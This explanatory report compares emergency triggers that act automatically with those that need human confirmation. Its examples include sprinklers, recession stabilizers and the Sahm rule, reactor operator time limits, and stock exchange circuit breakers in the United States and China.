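# Emergency triggers that act by themselves and triggers that need human confirmation

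## What self-executing and human-confirmed triggers are

An emergency trigger is a prewritten rule that ties a stated condition to an action. Governments, stock exchanges, hospitals and armies use such rules because an emergency leaves little time to decide what to do. If a trigger is self-executing, the action follows without a further human decision once the condition is recorded as met. With a confirmation trigger, someone must then decide whether to approve the action, and it goes ahead only if they do. The choice between the two arises with benefit payments that rise by law in a recession (automatic stabilizers), halts in share trading after a steep fall (circuit breakers), the Soviet nuclear retaliation system Perimeter and, more recently, plans to pause work on the most capable AI models.

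Fire sprinklers and smoke alarms show the difference. According to the Home Fire Sprinkler Coalition's *Do You Know the Facts About Home Fire Sprinklers?* (2022), the sprinkler closest to the fire opens when the temperature around it reaches 57 to 74°C, and neither smoke nor a smoke alarm can set it off. Nobody in the house has to agree, or even be awake. A smoke alarm only makes a noise, and the people who hear it decide whether to leave, look for the fire or treat it as a false alarm.

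Sprinklers are very reliable, but they sometimes fail. *NFPA sprinkler statistics*, by Bieber, summarises an April 2024 report by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the American sprinkler standards. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off and were effective in 97% of those, or about 89% overall. Among the systems that did not operate, 61% were off before the fire began, and manual intervention accounted for another 15%. This breakdown is rough because fire departments, not sprinkler specialists, collected the data. Someone who closes a sprinkler valve has in effect decided how the system will respond to a fire months later. People therefore keep some control over an automatic device, but they exercise it before the emergency, often without thinking about one.

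Reported reductions in fire deaths are larger for home sprinklers than for smoke alarms, but the gap is poor evidence for automatic action in itself. ANSI's *NFPA Promotes Smoke Alarm Week Theme* (2024) cites NFPA figures that working smoke alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by more than half, while the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* gives an 89% lower civilian death rate in fires with home sprinklers. The two figures have different baselines, homes with sprinklers are probably newer and have alarms too, and water can suppress a fire, which an alarm cannot do.

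### The parts of a trigger

Suppose an office has the same smoke alarm as the house, and office rules require a fire warden to decide whether to evacuate whenever the alarm sounds. The alarm is now part of a confirmation trigger, and the parts of that trigger can be compared with those of the sprinkler.

| Part | Meaning | Sprinkler | Office alarm with a warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity or event on which the trigger depends | Heat at the sprinkler | Smoke at the detector |
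| Threshold | The value at which the condition counts as met | A temperature between 57 and 74°C | A set density of smoke |
| Confirmer | The person or body whose approval the action needs | None | The warden |
| Action | What the rule brings about | Water flows | Staff leave |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides anything | Water flows | Staff stay |
| Override | The power to stop or reverse the action | Closing the valve | Calling off the evacuation |
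| Release condition | What must be true before the action ends | None; water runs until someone closes the valve | The fire brigade declares the building safe |

An override and a confirmer's refusal can have the same result, such as sprinklers staying off or staff not evacuating. But an override requires someone to intervene in an action already under way, while a confirmer can prevent the action simply by not responding, even if only because they are away.

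The release condition is the easiest part to leave out, as the sprinkler's empty cell suggests. Hospital planners have given it more thought. *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), a planning toolkit from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, covers both the shift to emergency care and the return to normal care. It lists signs for the return, including fewer emergency department visits and restored utilities.

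### The do-nothing test

A trigger is self-executing if, once its condition is recorded as met, the action happens even if everyone in authority does nothing. If someone has to act first, the trigger is human-confirmed, and that person is a confirmer, whatever the rule calls them. Some rules that people call automatic are human-confirmed because they require a signature.

The sprinkler passes and the office evacuation fails. A law under which the health minister "shall" close the border once new cases of a disease exceed 1,000 a day also fails if the closure needs the minister's order. A minister who does nothing may be in breach of the law, and a court may eventually say so, but the border stays open in the meantime. The minister is still a confirmer, because they can withhold the order even though they have no legal right to.

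The test says "in authority" because many actions need other people to carry them out, such as clerks who send payments and drivers who take out ambulances. It assumes that these people keep doing their jobs. Otherwise, only actions carried out entirely by machines would pass, and many ordinary laws would not count as automatic because a person has to carry them out.

A trigger with a veto window is also self-executing, because its action goes ahead unless someone stops it. The window is a fixed period between the trigger's firing and its action, during which a person can intervene.

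### Three places for judgment

People can exercise judgment when they write a trigger's condition, when they read the indicator, and when they take the action. A self-executing trigger removes only the last of these. An engineer still chose the temperature at which a sprinkler opens, with some idea of how hot a kitchen gets in summer. If that temperature is wrong, sprinklers will open too early or too late in every building that has them, and nobody will be at the valve to notice the mistake.

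In a sprinkler, reading the indicator is mechanical, but most other triggers require someone to judge whether the threshold has been met. Under a rule for accidents with more than 20 victims, a paramedic working at night beside an overturned coach has to decide whether to count the passengers who are walking around with bruises. The need for judgment also gives an opening to anyone who dislikes the action. The do-nothing test begins only once there is a record, so an official who would never dare to block the action may find it easy to delay the count.

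Some conditions leave so much to the reader's judgment that the trigger is not self-executing. The legal theorist Louis Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards explains why. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, whereas a judge or official decides what a standard required after people have acted.

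If a law says an agency "shall act if the risk is serious", someone must decide what "serious" means before the condition can be met. Until then, nothing happens. The trigger is therefore not self-executing, even though "shall" leaves no room for choice.

Redrafting the law so that the plant closes as soon as the agency finds the risk serious would not make the trigger self-executing. Closure would follow from the finding without a further step, so the trigger would pass the do-nothing test, taken literally. But an official who knows that the word "serious" will close the plant is deciding whether to close it. The test should therefore also require that a competent person can make the record without first forming a view on whether the action is a good idea. Counting cases of a disease can meet this requirement even when it takes great skill, but a finding of seriousness almost never does.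 Some cases in between will be hard to classify.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of detail, and does so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A formula with twelve variables is still a rule if its drafters fixed it beforehand, and "behave reasonably" is a standard even though it is very simple. This weakens the common objection that emergencies are too complicated for self-executing triggers. Drafters can write the complications they foresee into a trigger's condition, so the difficulty lies in those they cannot foresee.

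Kaplow argues that rules are typically more expensive to write, and standards more expensive to interpret and apply. Rules therefore tend to be worth the expense when the same situation recurs often, which suggests using a standard for a once-a-century disaster. But these are the costs of legal advice and courts, which can usually take their time. In an emergency, working out what "serious" means also uses up minutes in which action would help. This is a reason to prefer rules even for rare events, and its strength depends on how much time there is to act.

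### The scale of automation

Engineers faced the same problem when they designed remote-controlled machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how to divide the work of running an underwater vehicle between a human operator and a computer. They drew up a ten-level scale that runs from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything and ignoring the human. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in the form most people now quote.

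Triggers belong in the middle of the scale. At level 4 the computer only suggests a course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is a confirmation trigger. At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto and then acts, which is a self-executing trigger with a veto window. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in what it tells the human afterwards. The do-nothing test therefore separates level 5 from level 6. These are adjacent levels on a ten-level scale, and the operator might see nearly the same screen at both, but if the operator has fallen asleep, the vehicle moves only at level 6.

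Sheridan was later surprised, and a little worried, by how seriously people took these levels. A single scale is too crude because it suggests that every gain in automation is a loss of human control. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With the office alarm, the first two stages are automatic and a person does the third. The reverse is also possible. If a school closes whenever the caretaker's morning thermometer reading is below 10°C, a person takes the measurement, but the closure follows from the reading without a further decision. This trigger is self-executing even though it uses no automatic equipment, so "self-executing" does not mean "run by a computer".

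### Which triggers can follow a script

The Institute of Medicine toolkit is meant to help hospitals, ambulance services and health agencies decide in advance when to leave normal operations. It uses "trigger" more broadly than this report does, for any decision point, and divides triggers into scripted and non-scripted ones. Frontline staff can act on a scripted trigger at once, with minimal analysis, by following a checklist. The toolkit's example is a mass-casualty plan that staff activate if an incident involves more than 20 victims. With a non-scripted trigger, experts must first interpret the evidence and then fit the response to the case. The example given is declaring an influenza pandemic.

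The choice between a self-executing trigger and a human-confirmed one depends mainly on the quality of the data. A single case of anthrax is enough to act on, but several cases of diarrhoea in one town may be normal, so someone has to investigate whether they are an outbreak. The toolkit notes that even good data go through some checking, though much less.

The toolkit uses tornadoes to show the limits of scripts, even when an indicator seems clear. In 2011, one storm system produced a tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, and another that struck a neighbourhood of Minneapolis. Emergency services in Joplin rightly went straight to their disaster response. In Minneapolis, no ambulance service or hospital activated its disaster plan, because early reports indicated mostly minor injuries, well within what the city could handle on a normal day. A script that activated disaster plans after every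 tornado would have been wasteful there.

The Institute of Medicine concludes from this that the smaller a community is and the fewer resources it has, the more its triggers can follow a script, because almost any disaster will overwhelm it. Totals for a larger area can mislead, because a state may have free beds overall while some of its hospitals are far over capacity. This is expert advice from a planning committee, not a trial result, but the reasoning is plausible, and it suggests that a single number would be a poor basis for a national or worldwide trigger.

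According to the toolkit, a script may send too few resources or too many. A scripted trigger is also not necessarily self-executing. A mass-casualty plan passes the do-nothing test if ambulance crews may start it without asking anybody, but it fails if a hospital director has to release it, however short the checklist.

### False alarms, misses and the decision window

A trigger can fire when there is no emergency (a false alarm) or fail to fire when there is one (a miss). Lawyers call the same errors in rules overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness. For a given indicator, moving the threshold usually makes one error less common and the other more common.

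Here is an invented case. A town can close a floodgate when a gauge upstream shows high water. Out of 100 days of heavy rain, 10 bring a real flood. The town is choosing between two thresholds:

- **3 metres.** The gauge passes this mark on 24 days, and 9 of them are floods. That makes 15 false alarms and 1 miss.
- **4 metres.** The gauge passes this mark on 9 days, and 6 of them are floods. That makes 3 false alarms and 4 misses.

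The lower threshold avoids three misses but causes twelve extra false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss does more harm than four false alarms. That condition is easy to accept when the gate only blocks a side road for an afternoon. If closing the gate shut down a port, the town would have to compare the harms more carefully.

The decision window is the time between when a danger can first be detected and when action no longer helps. If water takes 60 minutes to travel from the gauge to the town and the gate takes 20 minutes to close, the window is 40 minutes. A confirmer who can look at the river and answer within ten minutes may prevent many of the false alarms without reducing the town's protection. One who needs an hour is worse than no confirmer, because the gate closes too late. This is not strictly a miss, since the trigger fired, but the town floods as it would after one.

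The time available to respond to an emergency varies widely. An NFPA vice president told TheBigRedGuide that people in a house fire could have as little as two minutes to get out. A smoke alarm can work in that time because the people who must decide what to do are already in the building and can respond by walking out.

False alarms can cause misses, which the flood example leaves out by treating the two separately. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024) cites nuisance alarms from cooking as the leading reason people disable smoke alarms, and in 46% of the home fires in which an alarm was present but did not operate, its batteries were missing or disconnected. So a threshold that seems acceptable because each false alarm causes only a minute's irritation may lead people to disable the alarm.

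### Warnings and sunset clauses

A confirmation trigger specifies an action and a person who must decide whether to take it, whereas a warning only gives people information. A home smoke alarm is just a warning, because no rule requires the people who hear it to decide anything. The office alarm is a confirmation trigger because the warden has a duty to decide.

The two types can overlap. *Warning Triggers in Environmental Hazards* (Cova, Dennison and colleagues, 2017) describes rules that recommend a particular protective action to a particular group once a preset condition occurs. For example, if a wildfire crosses a certain ridgeline, the community below is warned to evacuate. If the sirens sound on their own, the warning is self-executing, but each household still decides whether to leave. When someone describes a trigger as automatic, it is therefore useful to ask exactly which action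 is automatic.

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It passes the do-nothing test, because the power lapses if nobody votes. But its indicator is the calendar, so it cannot detect whether the emergency is over, is getting worse or never happened. It can still be useful as a backstop inside an emergency trigger. Suppose a curfew ends when hospital admissions fall below 50 a day, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The admissions threshold is a release condition, which depends on the state of the emergency. The 90-day limit is a sunset clause, which ends the curfew even if hospitals stop counting admissions.

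## The argument from speed, tested on recession spending

The usual case for self-executing triggers is that people take too long to decide. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. Harm grows while people deliberate.
2. Deliberation outlasts the decision window, so the decision comes too late to help.
3. The action works as well when nobody has reviewed it.

If all three premises are true, requiring human confirmation only adds damage. But an emergency can get worse every day and still leave time for a vote, and a timely action can do little good, so each premise needs its own evidence. Recession spending provides a lot of that evidence. The United States fights recessions partly with benefits that rise under existing law and partly with packages that Congress votes on, and the dates of both are on record.

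### How automatic stabilizers work

Automatic stabilizers are taxes and benefits that change with the economy under existing law. Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month and pays income tax at 10% on the first $20,000 of a year's earnings and 20% on the rest. In a normal year she earns $60,000, pays $10,000 in tax and keeps $50,000. Then a recession puts her out of work for six months. Her earnings fall to $30,000 and her tax to $4,000, while unemployment insurance pays her $2,500 a month, or $15,000 in all (untaxed, for simplicity). That leaves her with $41,000. She has lost $30,000 in earnings but has only $9,000, or 18%, less to spend. The government's budget absorbs the other $21,000 through lost tax and extra benefits.

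The laid-off worker had to file a claim and a clerk had to check it, but nobody in authority had to decide that there was a recession, or even notice one. The payments therefore pass the do-nothing test. When she finds work, her benefits stop and her taxes rise without anyone having to decide that the recession is over.

In *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* (November 2024), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the stabilizers raised federal deficits by an average of 0.4% of potential GDP a year from 1974 to 2023. Potential GDP is what the economy can produce with its workers and capital employed at the highest sustainable rate. The average is small partly because the stabilizers reduce deficits when the economy is strong. For 2024, when unemployment was low, CBO estimated that they would cut the deficit by $124 billion.

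### The cost of waiting

The premise that harm grows during a delay is the easiest to accept. The economist Claudia Sahm, who worked on forecasts at the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, explained in Krugman's *An Interview With Claudia Sahm* (2025) that people who lose their jobs, or fear they will, spend less, which leads to more layoffs. Even in the mild recession of 2001, unemployment rose by about two percentage points. Some of the damage outlasts the recession, especially for people starting their careers and for the long-term unemployed.

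A quick decision does not guarantee quick help, however. Blanchard and Summers (2020), in *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, simulated how the last three slumps before the pandemic might have gone if the Federal Reserve had been unable to cut interest rates. Peak unemployment would have been 1.3 to 1.7 points higher, and unemployment would have stayed above 6% for 14 to 21 more quarters. Yet the rate cuts made little difference during the recessions themselves, because they work slowly. In the model, a lasting cut of one percentage point takes four years to raise output by 1.9%. A central bank can decide on a cut in an afternoon, so nearly all of that delay comes after the decision, and a trigger that removes only the deliberation would save very little time here.

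### The three delays in 2008

Economists divide the delay in discretionary policy, which somebody has to choose each time, into recognition, decision and implementation. The American response to the recession of 2008–09 shows how long each stage can take.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The recession begins |
| 18 January 2008 | President Bush asks Congress for a stimulus package |
| 13 February 2008 | The Economic Stimulus Act becomes law |
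| May to July 2008 | Households receive their payments |
| 1 December 2008 | The National Bureau of Economic Research announces that a recession began in December 2007 |
| 17 February 2009 | A larger package, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, becomes law |

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body that dates American recessions, waits until the data are clear, and it took almost a year to recognize this one officially. Congress did not wait for the NBER and passed the first package less than four weeks after the president's request. The money took another eleven weeks to start arriving, almost three times as long as the decision had taken. According to Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems once legislators had settled the details, and it could not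 send payments at the peak of the tax season.

Sahm's chapter proposes a trigger based on unemployment, and she calculates that it would have fired in April 2008. An automatic scheme would therefore have paid out in April or May at the earliest, hardly sooner than the payments Congress had already approved. Legislators anticipated a downturn two months before the unemployment figures would have set off the trigger, so the claim that deliberation takes longer than the time available to decide is false for the first payment of 2008.

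Preparation would have helped more. About 17% of the 20 million people on Social Security or veterans' benefits were eligible for the 2008 payment but never got it, mostly because they did not normally file tax returns and the IRS had no time to find another way to reach them. An agency that knew the rules of the next payment years ahead could arrange to reach these people through the offices that already pay them, whether the payment started automatically or after a vote.

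Deliberation did more harm later in the slump. A temporary payroll tax cut needed three laws between December 2010 and February 2012. Congress let it expire at the end of 2012, when the alarm of 2008 had passed but unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its pre-recession level.

### The counterexample of March 2020

The CARES Act, the main American pandemic relief measure, became law on 27 March 2020. *Lessons Learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19* (Gelman and Stephens, 2022) dates the start of the recession to the same month. The first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April. Sahm had written in 2019 that an unprepared IRS could not send payments during that part of the year. Households received more than $800 billion in three rounds over less than a year.

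So a legislature can act fast, but the 2020 recession was unusually easy to recognise because its cause was obvious and millions of people lost their jobs within weeks. Sahm told Krugman that recessions do not normally develop like that. Blanchard and Summers found a mixed record in the previous three. In the early 1990s Congress did little until late in the slump, and for one quarter its policy made matters worse. It responded quickly in 2001 largely because the tax cuts were already on the government's agenda, and it responded quickly in 2008–09 because people feared a depression. Congress seems to act fast when it is frightened or already wants the measure, and neither may be true in an ordinary recession.

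Speed also did not ensure the right amounts. Sahm supported the pandemic payments, but said she would never have advised making the last cheque the biggest. She thinks the recovery is often the harder part, because by then politics overwhelms the discussion of how much support the economy needs.

Another argument for automatic support applies even when Congress acts quickly. Legislators who can pass a stimulus law in three weeks still have to spend those weeks on it. Econofact's *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in Fighting Recessions* points out that automatic support leaves policymakers more time for the problems specific to each crisis, such as testing and vaccines in 2020 or mortgages in the recession before that.

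The decision window in a recession has no definite end. Money that arrives three months late still helps people who are out of work, although it does less to prevent layoffs, and very late money may push up prices in a recovery. Share prices, by contrast, can collapse in minutes. For recessions, the premise about the decision window therefore has to become the weaker claim that each month of delay does harm, which a government can weigh against the value of a review.

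### Whether spending works without a review

An automatic payment can arrive on time and still fail to steady the economy. McKay and Reis (2016), in *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle*, used a model of the American economy and found that existing stabilizers do very little to reduce swings in output, even though they smooth total consumption. The textbook mechanism, in which people whose incomes hold up keep spending and so keep others in work, was negligible in the model. Programmes that reduce inequality or insure people against misfortune could have a larger effect.

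Lack of money does not explain the result. In slides from 2012, McKay and Reis quoted a CBO estimate that the stabilizers would cost $343 billion that year, or 35% of the deficit. The paper also finds that the stabilizers matter more when interest rates are near zero, and that they make people considerably better off by insuring them. Steadying output is only one of their purposes, and the worker in the example above would not judge her benefits by how well they do that.

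These findings come from a model, and the same economists later reported, in a passage quoted by Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that unemployment insurance does have a substantial stabilising effect. The 2016 result is still a reason not to assume that an automatic action works just because it arrives on time. Blanchard and Summers say the strength of the existing stabilisers comes from tax and spending decisions that had little to do with stabilisation. These programmes lacked a review at the drafting stage. A vote to confirm the same benefits in every recession would delay them without improving their design.

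The evidence for direct payments, which Sahm reviews in her chapter, is stronger. In 2001 and 2008 the IRS could not pay everyone at once, so it sent the money in an order set by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers. Those digits are effectively random, so researchers could compare households that had received the money with similar households that were still waiting. In 2008, households spent an estimated 50 to 90% of the payment within three months, including purchases such as cars.

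People seem to spend more when a payment arrives even if they knew it was coming, as Alaskans do with their yearly payment from the state's fund. A payment promised by a standing rule should therefore work about as well as one that Congress has just passed. The form of the payment matters more. When the government spread a tax credit across paychecks in 2009 and 2010, the share of people who planned to mostly spend it was about two-thirds as large as for the one-off payment of 2008.

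### Spending triggers and the Sahm rule

Blanchard and Summers suggest adding "semiautomatic stabilizers", tax or spending measures that start when a statistic crosses a threshold. "Semi" distinguishes these measures from income tax and ordinary unemployment insurance, which have no explicit threshold. It does not mean that a person has to approve anything. A semiautomatic stabilizer that needs no vote is a self-executing trigger. A few already exist, such as longer unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but they are too small to steady the economy much.

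They recommend unemployment as the indicator. Output can fall because demand has slumped, which stimulus can help with, or because the economy can produce less than before, which stimulus cannot help with. Two years ahead, they attribute 53 to 81% of the variation in unemployment to temporary shocks, compared with 11 to 25% for output. Unemployment is therefore a better guide to when spending can help, though they admit that temporary shocks correspond only roughly to slumps in demand.

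Sahm's trigger, now known as the Sahm rule, works this way. Let A be the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. Then:

**Sahm indicator = A this month − the lowest A of the previous 12 months**

The trigger fires when the result is 0.50 percentage points or more. Averaging keeps one odd month from setting it off, and measuring the rise rather than the level accounts for changes in normal unemployment over the decades.

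In July 2024, for example, unemployment was 4.3%, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May, for a three-month average of 4.13%. DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026) gives 3.60% as the lowest three-month average of the previous year, so the indicator stood at 0.53 and the trigger fired.

Under Sahm's proposal, households would then share a payment worth 0.7% of GDP. If unemployment went on to rise by at least two points, they would receive a second payment the following year. Later payments would shrink as unemployment fell. If the rate was 5% before the recession, peaked at 10% and is now 9%, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the original amount. Payments would end once unemployment was no more than two points above its pre-recession rate. Under this rule, some support would still have been due when the payroll tax cut lapsed.

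Sahm also describes a version that would need human confirmation. Congress would settle the size and form of the payments beforehand, the IRS would prepare its systems, and the trigger would start a vote. This version would keep most of the time saved by preparation.

Blanchard and Summers add that the right length for a stabilizer depends on what people expect Congress to do. They simulated a temporary tax credit for business investment during a slump that would otherwise cut output by 1.2%. If firms expect Congress to step in after a year, a four-quarter credit limits the initial fall to a little over 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for a twenty-quarter credit. The shorter credit works better because firms have to invest soon to get it. If nobody expects Congress to act, the length makes little difference to the credit's initial effect, and an open-ended credit is safer because nobody knows how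 long the slump will last.

### The false alarm of 2024

The rule's record before 2024 was good. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it had fired by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It fired too early in 1959 and 1969, and in November 1976 it fired without a recession. But nine recessions are a small sample, and no theory explains why the threshold should be half a point.

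The July 2024 signal was another false alarm. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter, employers were still adding jobs and layoffs were low. About a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, not from people losing work. Sahm herself did not believe a recession had begun. By April 2026, according to DataSetIQ, the NBER had not declared one for 2024 or 2025.

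If the law had made her payments automatic, the government would have sent out about $200 billion, or 0.7% of a GDP of roughly $29 trillion. That would have added to demand while inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target. If the law had required a vote first, Congress could have looked at the other data and declined to send the money.

But those other data were less reliable than they seemed. In *A Year With No Jobs*, an early 2026 post in the newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, Sahm expected revisions to show notably weaker employment in the summer and autumn of 2024. Unemployment had seemed inconsistent with the job numbers largely because those numbers take so long to correct. A confirmer who rejected the signal in August 2024 because hiring looked healthy would have been right that there was no recession, but would have judged partly from shaky job numbers.

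The indicator has stayed close to its threshold since. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows it falling from 0.43 in October 2024 to 0.27 in February 2025, then returning to 0.43 by November 2025. Moody's economists quoted in Magyar Hírlap's *Nő a munkanélküliség, nő a recesszió esélye* (2025) warned that the indicator would reach the threshold if unemployment stayed at 4.6% in December. In her post, Sahm put the indicator at 0.35. A rise of less than a tenth of a point in November would have triggered $200 billion in payments to households.

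Changing the indicator can give earlier warnings, but perhaps also more false ones. Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America's labour market* describes a version based on unemployment among black Americans and people aged 16 to 24. Excluding the pandemic, this version had signalled past recessions a month or two before the standard rule. It crossed its threshold in August 2025, but early the next year Sahm still saw no recession coming.

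Thresholds do not transfer easily between countries either. When Australian unemployment jumped in late 2026, Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) tested the rise against the 0.75-point threshold that Australia's central bank prefers and found that the rise was below it.

Sahm herself worried that stimulus might not suit the problem in 2026. Firms were neither hiring nor firing much, and since consumers and businesses were still spending, she doubted that weak demand was holding back hiring. Stimulus might then do little for people who cannot find a first job, even if unemployment rose enough to set off the trigger. This is the strongest evidence here against the premise that an action works as well without a review. Rising unemployment was linked to weak demand in past recessions, and a rule based on those recessions relies on that link still holding.

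### Time limits for reactor operators

Nuclear engineers use the premise about the decision window as a design rule. For each type of accident, they compare how soon the plant needs a protective action with how long operators would need to take it reliably. SSR-2/1, the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for nuclear power plant design, requires automatic safety actions wherever an event calls for a prompt and reliable response. Designers may rely on operators only if there is enough time between detecting the event and having to act, and written procedures cover what to do. They must also assess whether an operator who misreads the situation could make it worse.

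The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and respond. A common figure internationally is 30 minutes, which is also the long-standing rule in Germany. Automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for that long after an accident begins, without help from the control room. A pump that must start within two minutes needs an automatic start, but an operator may start one that the plant can do without for two hours.

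Designers plan for the time people reliably need to respond, which is longer than their best time. By that standard, Congress's three-week response in March 2020 is weak evidence that it can be trusted to act in time, and its slow response in the early 1990s counts for at least as much. But a reactor core can melt within hours, whereas unemployment stays high for years after a recession and late support still does some good. An engineer could reasonably leave the first stimulus payment to a vote, as long as Congress had set the amounts and the IRS had prepared its systems beforehand.

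## Stock exchange halts: automatic rules compared with officials' decisions

The argument that automatic triggers act faster should be strongest for stock exchanges, where there may be only minutes to decide. Many exchanges halt trading automatically once prices have moved too far, while others let their managers decide.

Trading halts are meant to stop a downward spiral in prices, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this with a run on a bank. A pause gives investors time to find out whether any news explains the fall.

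### The American rule, step by step

The American rule, the market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB), covers every stock exchange in the country. Its indicator is the S&P 500, an index of the shares of 500 large companies. Each morning a shared data system calculates three levels from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the levels are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The system checks the index every second from the opening at 9.30am.

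| Fall from the previous close | Before 3.25pm | From 3.25pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

When the index reaches a threshold, the system sends out a message and the exchanges stop trading. After a 15-minute halt, they reopen each share with an auction. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so trading does not stop again if the index hovers around a 7% fall after reopening. The late-afternoon exception makes sense because a halt at that hour would take up much of the time left before the 4pm close.

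Nobody has to approve a halt, so the rule passes the do-nothing test. However, CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, halts trading manually when its staff hear of the breach on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The staff had no decision to make, but the delay was still far longer than the one second between index readings.

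These details and the history that follows come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and advisers from six financial firms wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The present thresholds are the fourth set. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. The next year the exchanges adopted halts at falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then 12% and 19%. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. In October 1997 a fall of 4.54% stopped trading, even though the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points. The Dow dropped another 200 points after the market reopened, and the second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen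 that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and concluded that the thresholds were much too low.

The exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and some shares traded at one cent, but the fall did not trigger a market-wide halt. The 10% halt would not have applied anyway, because the crash began at 2.32pm, two minutes after its cut-off. Prices recovered within minutes, at about the time of an automatic five-second pause in S&P 500 futures trading. The exchanges settled on the present thresholds in 2012, and they made this and each earlier revision between crises, when people had months to debate the changes.

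### The four halts of March 2020

The rule fired four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01am | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds without problems, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Prices were more volatile than usual on those days, but volatility returned to about the level of the surrounding weeks soon after trading reopened. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended, appeared to have calmed the market and had done no harm.

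This judgement comes from people who run the rule or trade under it, and volatility might have subsided without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a baseline group over the same period. The halts made prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. But they also increased trading and brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen hardest, so the overall finding is still favourable.

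Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who is more sceptical. Chen found no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached 7%, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, all four halts were false alarms, though they stopped trading for only an hour in total.

Traders also got used to the rule. After the first halt, several members of an industry task force questioned stopping a market that had barely opened. They changed their minds over the next two weeks, as people learned what to expect. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, perhaps partly because traders were used to the rule by then.

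### China's four-day experiment

China's regulator drafted its own rule in September 2015, a turbulent year for Chinese shares, and the rule took effect on the first trading day of 2016. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted trading for the rest of the day.

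Both halts took effect on the first day, Monday 4 January. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first at about 1.13pm, and prices plunged again when trading resumed. On Thursday the 5% halt came soon after the opening. Once it ended, the index took one minute to reach the 7% threshold, as DW reported, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. By then Shanghai shares had lost 12% since New Year's Eve.

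China's regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but conceded it had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together.

The Chinese design resembled the American rule of 1997 more than the one in force in New York at the time. After the first halt, anyone in Shanghai who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. In New York, the second halt came only after a further fall of six points, and it lasted just 15 minutes. The Chinese failure was not entirely a surprise, because Americans had already suspected in 1997 that thresholds set close together and an early closure had added to the selling after the first halt.

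### The magnet effect

Economists call this early selling the magnet effect, because the approaching halt seems to pull prices towards it. Suppose a fund must raise cash by tomorrow morning and would normally sell its shares gradually over the afternoon. The index is down 6%, and the market will close if the fall reaches 7%. Waiting could leave the fund unable to sell, so it sells everything now. Other funds do the same, and their combined selling pushes the fall to 7% and closes the market.

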